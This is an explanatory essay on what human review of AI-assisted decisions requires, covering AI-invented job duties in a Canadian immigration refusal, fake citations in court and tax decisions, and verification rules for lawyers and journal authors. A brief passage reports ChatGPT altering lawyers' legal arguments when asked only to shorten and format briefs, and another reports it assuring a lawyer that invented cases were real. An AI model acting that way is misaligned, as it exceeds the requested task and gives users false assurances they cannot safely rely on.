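# What a reviewer must check for an AI-assisted decision to count as reviewed

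## What a review is and which errors it has to catch

Human review of AI output means a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as text, code, a score or a recommendation, before anyone acts on it. Lawyers review AI-drafted court filings, auditors review AI summaries of company records, programmers review AI-written code, and officials review AI-assisted decisions about visas, taxes and benefits. The review normally ends in a signature or an approval, which looks the same whether the person compared every statement with the file, checked a few of them, or read nothing. Courts, journals, regulators and employers have therefore had to work out what a person must do before a decision counts as reviewed. People also use "review" for several different jobs, and one real decision illustrates most of them.

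### One refusal letter

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist. Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was working as a post-doctoral researcher at McMaster University. The department said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. In *When AI gets it wrong*, the Canadian lawyer Powell (2026) lists the duties the department attributed to her: wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done this work or claimed to have done it.

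The letter also carried a disclaimer that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes the Toronto Star's account of the disclaimer. Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read that job description and believed it matched his client, and requested reconsideration. The department reopened the file.

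It is unclear from the published accounts how the duties got into the letter, or how much of it a model wrote. The lawyer thinks the system hallucinated the duties, but it may instead have copied them from somebody else's file.

The case has all the parts of a review. The *output* is the generated text about Adé's job. It consists of *claims*, which are statements that someone can check one at a time, such as that Adé assembles control circuits, that she builds robot panels, and that these duties differ from the ones in her application. Each claim should have a *source*, here the application form and the employment documents. The *reviewer* is the officer, and the *decision* is the refusal. In this case the same officer reviews and decides, but in a law firm or an audit team those are often different people. A *source check* compares a claim with the original document instead of with the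 AI's account of that document. A single source check on any of the listed duties would have exposed the problem.

### Accuracy, the decision and the system

An officer who says "I reviewed it" about such a letter may have checked whether the output is accurate, meaning whether Adé does the work described. Or the officer may have considered whether the decision is right, meaning whether Adé qualifies given the evidence and the rules. The department could also point to tests of whether the system is reliable, meaning how often it describes applicants' jobs correctly over many files. The answers to these three questions can differ, so checking one does not replace checking another.

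In an Indian tax case, the AI output was wrong, but the court did not rule on whether the decision was wrong too. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment against the company KMG Wires. The legal news site Bar & Bench reports that the assessing officer had demanded ₹27.91 crore (about 279 million rupees) and relied on three AI-generated court decisions that do not exist. The judges wrote that officials must cross-verify such results before using them. Taxscan notes that they took no view on whether the disputed additions to the company's income were correct and sent the matter back for a fresh order.

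An accurate output can also lead to a wrong conclusion. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), distinguishes the risk of a deficient output from the risk that someone misuses a sound one. In an example from the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), an AI tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the lease sections. Even if every claim in the summary is true, the auditor mistakes it for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations in them. The equivalent in Adé's case would be an officer reading a correct list of her research duties and wrongly concluding that research did not fit the category she had applied under.

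An inaccurate claim matters more when the decision depends on it. On November 3, 2026, in *Horvath v. Canada*, a Federal Court judge considered a tribunal's decision to strip a man of refugee status. The tribunal had quoted the court as saying that Canadian courts consistently treat criminal harassment as a serious non-political crime, but no such passage exists in the court's rulings. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge would have found it inconsequential if the tribunal had forgotten to cite a real authority, and that an accurate paraphrase with no citation would not have troubled him much either. He sent the decision back because the invented quotation appeared to answer the pivotal question in the case. The man's lawyer does not think AI was involved and blames carelessness. The judge's distinction applies equally to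 an AI draft, so a reviewer with little time should know which claims the decision depends on.

Testing the system is also different from reviewing a decision. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool built on the model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, states that 9% of the summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went to all caseworkers in April 2026, and between April and July Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries it generated. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed the ministry's checks. The ministry has not published the marking form, so it is hard to know how bad a summary had to be to fail.

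The Home Office can learn something about the tool from a sample like that, but the sample doesn't protect an applicant whose summary fell outside it unless the Home Office acts on what it finds. The accuracy of that applicant's summary still depends on the model and on a caseworker opening the transcript. The same limit applies to *tool certification*, in which a firm tests and approves an AI tool for a given use before staff rely on it. Certification can justify a lighter review of each output, but it does not count as a review of any output.

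### Five ways an output can be deficient

The FRC sorts the deficiencies of language-model outputs into five kinds. It wrote the list for auditors, but nothing in the definitions is specific to auditing. In the table below, the hallucination example comes from Adé's letter, and the other examples are made-up variations on the letter.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | Adé "builds robot panels" |
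| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is missing | Nothing in the letter mentions the university's description of her research |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of real information | Some guest teaching appears as her main occupation |
| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The duties are correct, but the letter treats "post-doctoral" as proof that she was a student |
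| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or contradicts earlier outputs without a reason | She is a research fellow in one paragraph and an electrician in the next |

The boundaries between kinds of error are not sharp. If the robot panels came from another applicant's file, the model did not strictly make them up, and the fault lies in whatever fetched the wrong document. The officer cannot tell from the letter which error occurred, and does not need to, because comparing the claim with Adé's own documents shows that it is wrong in either case.

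Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. A reviewer could verify every sentence of a letter and never learn that it leaves out the most important document. Auditors have long dealt with the same problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards in the United States, points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from a source that would contain the missing items, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales. Similarly, the reviewer of a refusal letter has to start from the applicant's file and work out what the letter should contain.

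The KMG Wires order contained this sort of error as well as the invented cases. According to the headnote in *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*, the officer disallowed some purchases on the grounds that the supplier had not answered a notice, although the supplier had filed a detailed reply with supporting documents. The headnote does not attribute this error to AI. A reviewer could have caught the fabrications by looking up the three cases, but would have had to check the tax file to find the reply.

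Checking a claim against its source cannot catch an error in the source, because the two agree. If Adé's employer had described her job wrongly, a model could have summarised the description perfectly and the letter would still have been wrong. The FRC treats poor source material as a cause of deficient outputs, not as a sixth kind of deficiency.

### Error rate, catch rate and the two kinds of mistake

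The *error rate*, *p*, is the share of claims in an output that are wrong before review. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of those wrong claims that the reviewer finds. If a letter makes 40 claims and 2 are wrong, *p* is 5%. If the reviewer finds one of the two, *d* is 50%, and one *surviving error* goes out with the letter. The expected number of surviving errors is the number of claims × *p* × (1 − *d*), assuming the reviewer corrects every error found. Omissions need a separate count because a missing item is not a claim.

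Published error rates often use a different unit. The Home Office figure of 22% is a share of summaries. Suppose that a summary contains 30 claims, that one wrong claim is enough to fail it, and that claims go wrong independently. Then a 22% failure rate corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.8% per claim. The figure per summary matters more to an asylum seeker, who has just one, while the figure per claim gives a better idea of the caseworker's task, which is to find an occasional wrong statement in a long run of correct ones.

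The catch rate also differs from the share of claims the reviewer looked at. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) In Adé's case, if the disclaimer is true, the officer looked at all the generated content and missed the error that the refusal depended on. Nobody can determine *d* from the finished work, because a reviewer who reports one error may have found the only one or one of ten. Measuring a catch rate therefore requires an independent count of the errors.

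A *false acceptance* happens when the reviewer approves an output that is wrong, and a *false rejection* when the reviewer turns down one that is right. Both terms refer to the output, not the applicant, so in Adé's case the officer falsely accepted a letter that refused her. Auditors have matching terms, incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection, and the PCAOB regards incorrect rejection as mainly a matter of efficiency. An auditor who wrongly suspects a balance does more work, which ordinarily leads to the right answer. An incorrect acceptance doesn't prompt that extra work.

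That argument holds only where a rejection leads to more work. If an official distrusts and ignores a correct AI warning about a forged document, nobody may look at the document again.

In research on how people use AI advice, the same two mistakes are called over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). The paper also separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still have to go along with it. A person who approves everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. A reviewer's record of correct decisions is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer contributed anything.

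*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision becomes in effect automated when the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Reviewers can also miss errors for other reasons. The EDPS describes Polish job-centre advisers who, between 2014 and 2019, had the power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. But they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so training the advisers to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped much.

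### Two senses of "reviewed"

When people say that a decision counts as reviewed, they may mean that an authority, such as a court, a regulator or an employer, accepts that someone met a duty to review it. They may instead mean that the check in fact lowered the chance of error. The first is a formal sense of the word and the second a practical one. The EDPS is after the practical sense when it defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, in contrast to a procedural formality. (Legal tests for human involvement use similar words, with meanings of their own.)

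Judging whether a check counts as a review in the practical sense means comparing it with sending out the same output unreviewed. A careful check of a correct letter changes nothing in it, but still counts because it would probably have caught an error if there had been one. A review can also do harm if the reviewer "corrects" claims that were true.

A common failure is that staff are formally responsible for reviewing decisions but don't properly review them in practice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer matched tax records with welfare records to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

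Adé's refusal looks similar, though the evidence is weaker. IRCC's briefing note for Parliament, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, states that officers make all final refusals "after thorough review", and the disclaimer gave the same assurance about her letter. Competent reviewers miss things too, so one miss does not prove that the officer checked nothing. But an officer who had an immunologist's file open would be unlikely to overlook robot panels in it.

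People can easily answer a question about one sense with a fact about the other. In April 2026, a senator asked what guarantees there were that AI mistakes would not hold back qualified immigration applicants (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). The government's representative replied that AI makes no final decisions and that the process always includes human intervention. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the humans catch.

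Practical review can also exist without formal review. Suppose a colleague of the officer compares every duty with the employer's letter, strikes out the robot panels and corrects the draft, but keeps no record and has no legal power to decide the application. The draft is now much less likely to be wrong, but if the rules require a documented check by an authorised officer, a court could still treat it as unreviewed.

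An output can be accurate without either kind of review. An AI tool converted the FRC's AI guidance from a PDF into a web copy, which the FRC publishes with a warning that no human has verified the conversion. The five definitions of deficient output in the web copy still match the PDF word for word.

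## What courts require lawyers to check

A lawyer's signature on a court filing has long had a defined legal meaning, which gave courts a starting point for deciding what reviewing an AI draft involves. They had to decide quickly, because within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, lawyers were filing briefs that cited nonexistent cases. A brief is easier to check than most AI output because nearly every legal claim in it should come with a citation to a decision that the reviewer can look up.

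### Five checks on a citation

Suppose a tenant's lawyer files a brief arguing that landlords must repair a broken boiler within two days. The brief cites a 1998 appeal decision and quotes a sentence from it. A reviewer needs to know whether the decision exists, contains the quoted sentence word for word, supports the two-day rule, and is still good law, and whether the argument helps the tenant.

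Checking that a case exists takes the least legal skill. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions with a citation lookup tool. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the project, lists what catches each kind of mistake and gives the lookup tool for fake citations. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database and flags the ones it cannot find. The reviewer still has to compare the case names, because a fake citation can match a real case. This happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, where one invented decision had the volume and page number of an unrelated case.

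Hicks's table has no separate entry for false quotations, though they seem to be a growing share of the problem. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, said that the errors are now often "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", as Calvert (2026) reports. A reviewer can't catch these by looking up the citation, and has to open the decision and search for the quoted words.

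Even an exact quotation can mislead. The sentence about boilers might come from a passage where the judge summarises an argument before rejecting it. To catch this, a reviewer has to do a *support check*, which means reading the cited source to see whether it supports the point it is cited for. Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case" but offers no tool for it.

The 1998 decision might also have supported the two-day rule until a higher court overruled it in 2015. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators require a paid subscription, but the Free Law Project is building a free one.

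No database shows whether an argument helps the client. Hicks describes tests, published by the legal AI company Harvey, of AI-written briefs. In them, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors can look like ordinary legal writing, and the cited cases are real. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a needless concession. A dropped argument does not appear in the brief, so the lawyer has to start from the earlier filings to find it.

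One filing can fail several of these checks. According to Mondaq, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) for more than 24 fake citations, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and citations that did not support the point.

### Asking a chatbot is not a check

In *Mata*, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which supplied several decisions that do not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

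Schwartz checked by asking the same model that had made the error, so this was not a source check. He would have learned more by looking up a single case in one of those databases.

Checking with a different model is somewhat better, but it did not prevent false citations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and then used other AI tools to check for errors. He told the Daily Journal that he "looked at the format, not the content", made a PDF and filed it. According to the law firm Proskauer (2025), 21 of the 23 citations in the opening brief were to cases that did not contain the quotations or topics attributed to them, and some of the cases did not exist. The court fined him $10,000.

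The California Court of Appeal (2025) published the opinion as a warning. The judges wrote that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. This standard is demanding but efficient, because a lawyer who reads the cited decision finds out in one sitting whether it exists, whether the quotation is exact and whether the case supports the point. That leaves only the citator search and the judgement about the client.

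### What the rules cover

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 governs filings in the federal trial courts. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law. Its factual contentions must have evidentiary support, or be likely to have it after further investigation. The rule does not mention AI or list any checks, but judges have readily applied it to filings with AI-generated citations. Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". In July 2025 a federal court in Colorado sanctioned two lawyers under Rule 11 for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, as National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025) describes.

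The judge in that case, Nina Wang, now requires a *signed certificate*, a statement to the court that a named person has carried out stated checks. Under her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), every filing since December 1, 2025 must state whether anyone used generative AI to draft it, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign. If they used AI, they certify that AI-drafted language, including language a person later edited, was "personally reviewed by the filer or another human for accuracy" and that all citations refer to real authorities. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can file a corrected version.

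Appeals from Wang's court go to the Tenth Circuit in Denver, which on November 20, 2026 became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves. The Russian legal news agency behind РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), drawing on Reuters and the court's published materials, lists the checks that a person must make on an AI-assisted filing:

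- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- the cited decisions support the arguments.

*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) gives a shorter version, in which filers certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. It is safer to assume that this includes checking that each authority supports the point it is cited for. If a filer violates the rule, the court can treat an issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal, impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

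Three states have their own versions, which took effect in June 2026:

- **Connecticut.** Anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing must "independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI", in the words of Practice Book Section 4-9 as Mealey's' *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* quotes it. The signature on a pleading now also certifies compliance with that section. A filer who fails to verify can lose the case by default.
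- **Florida.** The Florida Supreme Court (2026), in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, added a sentence to what every signature represents, namely that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". The court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI certificates and disclosure requirements.
- **New York.** Lawyers do not have to disclose AI use but must verify that a filing contains no fabricated cases, statutes or citations and no other false information, as LexBlog (2026) explains.

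In the table, "indirectly" means that a broader duty covers the check, and "unclear" means that the published wording could support either reading.

| Rule or ruling | Case exists | Quotation exact | Supports the point | Still good law | Serves the client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 11 | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
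| Judge Wang's order | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Connecticut Section 4-9 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Florida rule 2.515(d)(2) | Yes | Unclear | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| New York Part 161 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| *Noland* (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

The last column is empty because these rules protect the court and the other side from false statements. A lawyer who gives up a good argument mainly hurts the client, and professional duties of competence and malpractice claims deal with that. One local rule, from the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California, goes slightly further and requires anyone who files AI-generated material to review it for completeness as well as accuracy.

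Connecticut's duty applies to material "produced by generative AI", so a lawyer has to know which citations those are, whereas Florida's applies to every authority in the filing. Florida's signers vouch for the document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge, but the new sentence about authorities has no such qualification. On its face, an honest mistake about whether a case exists would breach it, although the court has discretion over sanctions.

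### Whether a lawyer can delegate the check

*Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on July 10, 2026, is the clearest ruling so far on what lawyers must check. Del Biaggio's lawyer, Floyd, had used generative AI to add material to the opening brief during recesses in another trial. Some quotations in the brief were fictitious, and the court noted that they were not on tangential points. The law professor Eugene Volokh reprints much of the opinion at Reason.

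Floyd said his office had a protocol for a human to verify all AI outputs against primary sources, and he blamed a "communication error". His paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft. He had asked her to verify the new quotations, but she thought he had already done so.

The court held that Floyd's plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked. The State Bar guidance he relied on requires a *lawyer* to review AI outputs for accuracy, including the legal analysis and citations, and he had never planned for a lawyer to read the cases he added. The court thought his being busy with a trial made matters worse, because he was leaving a paralegal to verify what he had written about cases he had apparently never seen.

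The judges also pointed to a warning sign. The quotations made Floyd's argument in exactly the terms he wanted, and one supposedly came from a 26-year-old California Supreme Court decision, yet he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. This is a better argument for personal review than the wording of the guidance. A paralegal can compare a quotation with a decision as well as a lawyer can, but Floyd was best placed to notice that the AI's quotations fit his argument suspiciously well.

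Floyd learned of the problem from the other side's motion for sanctions but withdrew the misstatements by letter more than three months later, a few days before oral argument. The court ordered him to pay the court $1,500. His client still won what will probably be the most cited part of the appeal. California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees* reports that the court reversed a ruling that paralegal work could not be compensated under the fees clause in the parties' contract. The same opinion therefore recognised the value of paralegals' work while refusing to let it replace the lawyer's own reading.

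How much the lawyer must read is less clear. *Noland* covers every citation, but the *Del Biaggio* court, in explaining the fine, referred to Floyd's duty "to review personally the principal legal authority on which his argument relied". A lawyer might argue from *Del Biaggio* that a paralegal can check the minor citations without the lawyer, but relying on that argument would be risky because the State Bar guidance covers all outputs.

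Outside California, the wording is often looser about who must do the checking. Wang accepts review of AI-drafted text by "another human", although under her sample certificate the counsel of record reviews all cited authority. The Tenth Circuit requires verification by a human, so a paralegal would qualify. Even where someone else may check, the signer is still responsible for the result. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after they admitted not vetting citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found all three lawyers on a brief in breach of professional conduct rules but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief from co-counsel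 at the last minute.

A paralegal or a lookup tool can do a useful first check, particularly of whether the cited cases exist and the quotations are accurate. In California, a lawyer must then read the cases.

*Del Biaggio* also shows that a check covers only the version the reviewer saw. The paralegal's work on the earlier draft was apparently sound, and the errors came in afterwards. Something similar happened with two briefs filed in the Connecticut Supreme Court in January 2026. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT to help cut duplicate passages, meet the word limit and format the text. Read (2026) reports in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* that they told the court ChatGPT had altered their legal arguments without their noticing. Someone therefore has to check the citations again after the last AI edit, even if the edit was only meant to shorten the brief.

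### Opponents and judges

The other side's lawyers often find the errors first. Avianca's lawyers told the court in *Mata* that they could not locate several of the cited cases. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, the Tenth Circuit looked into a brief by a lawyer representing herself because the airline could not find cases she had cited. The judges could not find seven of the cases and identified an invented quotation (Colorado Politics, 2026). They fined her $1,000 and reported her to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, where she is licensed (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, 2026).

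None of the rules above requires lawyers to check their opponent's citations, but courts increasingly treat this as something a careful lawyer would do. In *Al-Hamim*, the Colorado Court of Appeals declined to sanction a man who had filed hallucinated citations, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court or asked for sanctions. The law firm Spencer Fane concluded that lawyers should "always check your opponent's citations". In *Noland*, the court refused to make the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations pay the other side anything, because the other side had not noticed them either.

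The Bansens were the first to identify some of Floyd's misstatements, and the court accepted that such errors waste opposing counsel's time, but it declined to award the Bansens sanctions. The Connecticut rule also relieves judges and clerks of any duty to review filings for compliance. If neither the filer nor the court checks a filing, only the opponent is left to do it, and a self-represented opponent may not know how.

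Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. In a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had misquoted earlier decisions. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had paused a state law on diversity programmes in public schools with an order that named people who were not parties and quoted words that are not in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

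Wingate then introduced an independent review by a second law clerk and had staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to each final draft. Those copies should make invented cases and quotations much easier to spot. A reviewer would still have had to compare an order with the case file to see that it named the wrong parties.

### Whether the number of cases is rising

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Hicks reports that it held more than 2,000 decisions from around the world by November 17, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In November 2025, the New York Times had put the total at about 500.

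Yet on November 25, 2026 Henderson reported Charlotin's finding that such cases had decreased during the year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. This is compatible with a total that has roughly quadrupled in twelve months, since a running total keeps growing even when new cases become rarer. The simplest explanation is that the monthly number peaked, perhaps early in 2026, and has fallen since. Some of the growth may also come from older decisions that Charlotin added late. The totals are not enough to settle either point, because an average of about 125 additions a month fits both a steady flow and a peak followed by a decline.

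Even a good monthly series would only imperfectly track what lawyers are filing. Courts often rule months after a brief arrives, so decisions from late 2026 partly reflect briefs filed early that year. The count would rise if opponents checked more carefully, even if the briefs stayed the same. It would fall if errors shifted from fake cases to false quotations, which are harder to notice. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. It does show that the problem is common enough to plan for, and that licensed lawyers account for about 40% of the known cases.

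### Whether certificates only duplicate Rule 11

Many lawyers think that AI certificates are pointless because the duty to check filings already exists. In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*). The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. Jonathan Tropp, a partner at the law firm Day Pitney, makes a similar point about Connecticut's proposed rule in the firm's *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys* (2026), calling it ironic that courts think they need a new rule for something "very clearly already within their power". Instead of requiring a separate certificate, the Tenth Circuit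 Bankruptcy Appellate Panel treats the signature on any filing as one.

The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings, but that the court keeps seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody has checked properly, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). That is a reason to try something, but it isn't evidence that a certificate will work, because a lawyer who files a brief without reading it can also sign the certificate without reading it.

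Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a busy lawyer can persuade himself that a paralegal's check was reasonable. A certificate that lists specific checks, including that "the cited decisions support the arguments", is harder to misunderstand. It also simplifies enforcement, because the court can ask whether the person did what the certificate states instead of debating how much inquiry the circumstances called for. Most of the people in Charlotin's database have no lawyer, and many of them have probably never heard of Rule 11. The rule also doesn't govern the appeals courts, which have their own rules.

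These replies work only for certificates that name the checks. Gary Sasso, a lawyer at the firm Carlton Fields, criticized the Fifth Circuit's draft for the opposite reason, that it required too little. In an email that Courthouse News (2024) published with the other comments, he called it "almost worse than no policy at all". A lawyer could have ChatGPT write the brief, get a first-year associate to confirm that the cases existed and said what the brief reported, and certify the result. He is right that this would leave the argument itself unexamined, and the newer certificates don't require anyone to examine it either.

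Florida's rule addresses much of the complaint about duplication. The state's Supreme Court thought the local certificates were reasonable but found that they had created a patchwork of obligations, so it replaced them with one sentence in the general signature rule. Lawyers there do not have to attach an extra form or disclose AI use, and the signature covers a citation whether it came from a model, a colleague or an old brief. The rule's weakness is that "accurately cited" does not make clear whether the signer must have read the case.

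## What journals and conferences require authors and reviewers to check

In court, the lawyer who signs a brief answers for all of it, but scientific publishing splits the work between authors, editors and peer reviewers. Peer reviewers are researchers in the same field and are usually unpaid. Because the work is split, each person can easily assume that someone else has checked the references. The best-documented failures come from artificial intelligence research, where conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. The largest conferences include NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML for machine learning, and ACL for computational linguistics.

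### Who answers for what

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should tell the journal how they used AI and carefully review what it produced. They should not list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the work.

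According to ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, authors should verify references against the original sources or a database such as PubMed, and make sure they are not relying on retracted articles. They should also "be able to attest that the references cited support the associated statement", which a PubMed search alone does not establish. Courts expect similar checks from lawyers, who must make sure that the cases they cite have not been overruled.

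The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, tightened its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors may no longer use AI to generate or format references. They may still use it to search the literature or help prepare the manuscript if they disclose this and verify the results. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the journals' reminder that authors are responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans".

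Peer reviewers advise on whether the work is good enough to publish. According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the editor doesn't have to follow their advice and is ultimately responsible for what the journal prints. Reviewers are also responsible for their own reviews. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, those who want help from AI should follow the journal's policy or ask permission, disclose the use, and make sure the result is valid. Editors set that policy. Under ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, they should also ask authors about AI use and bear in mind that some will not admit to it.

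ICLR's 2026 rules require both authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and hold both responsible for false statements the model produces. Even if a model does an entire piece of research, a human author must be accountable for it.

| Person | Answers for | Usually does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Every statement, figure and reference in the paper | Nothing is exempt |
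| Peer reviewer | The judgement of the work, and the accuracy of the review | Raw data, code, each reference |
| Editor | The decision to publish, and the policy on AI | The same, unless the journal has a check of its own |

### What peer reviewers leave out

ICML expects its 2026 reviewers to read the entire body of a paper, "but not necessarily appendices and supplementary material", which is where machine learning authors usually put proofs, experimental details, data and code. NeurIPS has a similar format, with nine pages of main text followed by appendices of any length. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload their code but does not require it, and accepts reasons why a reviewer cannot run the code, such as a need for specialised hardware.

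ICMJE's list of reviewers' duties covers confidentiality, promptness, courtesy and conflicts of interest. It does not include reanalysing data or looking up references. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but a reviewer can follow that instruction by reporting a reference that happens to look odd, without looking up all of them. At two minutes each, looking up 50 references would take 100 minutes, and three reviewers of the same paper would each do the same work.

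ICMJE notes that some journal editors ask an independent biostatistician to analyse a clinical trial's data before accepting the paper. This is *reperformance*, which means independently redoing the work and comparing the results. It tests more than rerunning the authors' code does. If the code counts some patients twice, a rerun will reproduce the published figure, but a fresh analysis will probably produce a different one.

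Other medical journals only ask authors to state whether outsiders may see the data, so readers cannot infer from "peer reviewed" that anyone has repeated the analysis. The work involved is one likely reason journals and conferences don't require this. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. If rerunning the code took one person one day per paper, the accepted papers alone would require about 24 years of work, plus computing resources. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem, but most papers report experiments.

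That leaves reviewers to make judgements, and they often disagree. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, describe a NeurIPS experiment in which different committees reviewed the same submissions and reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers.

### Invented references at NeurIPS 2025

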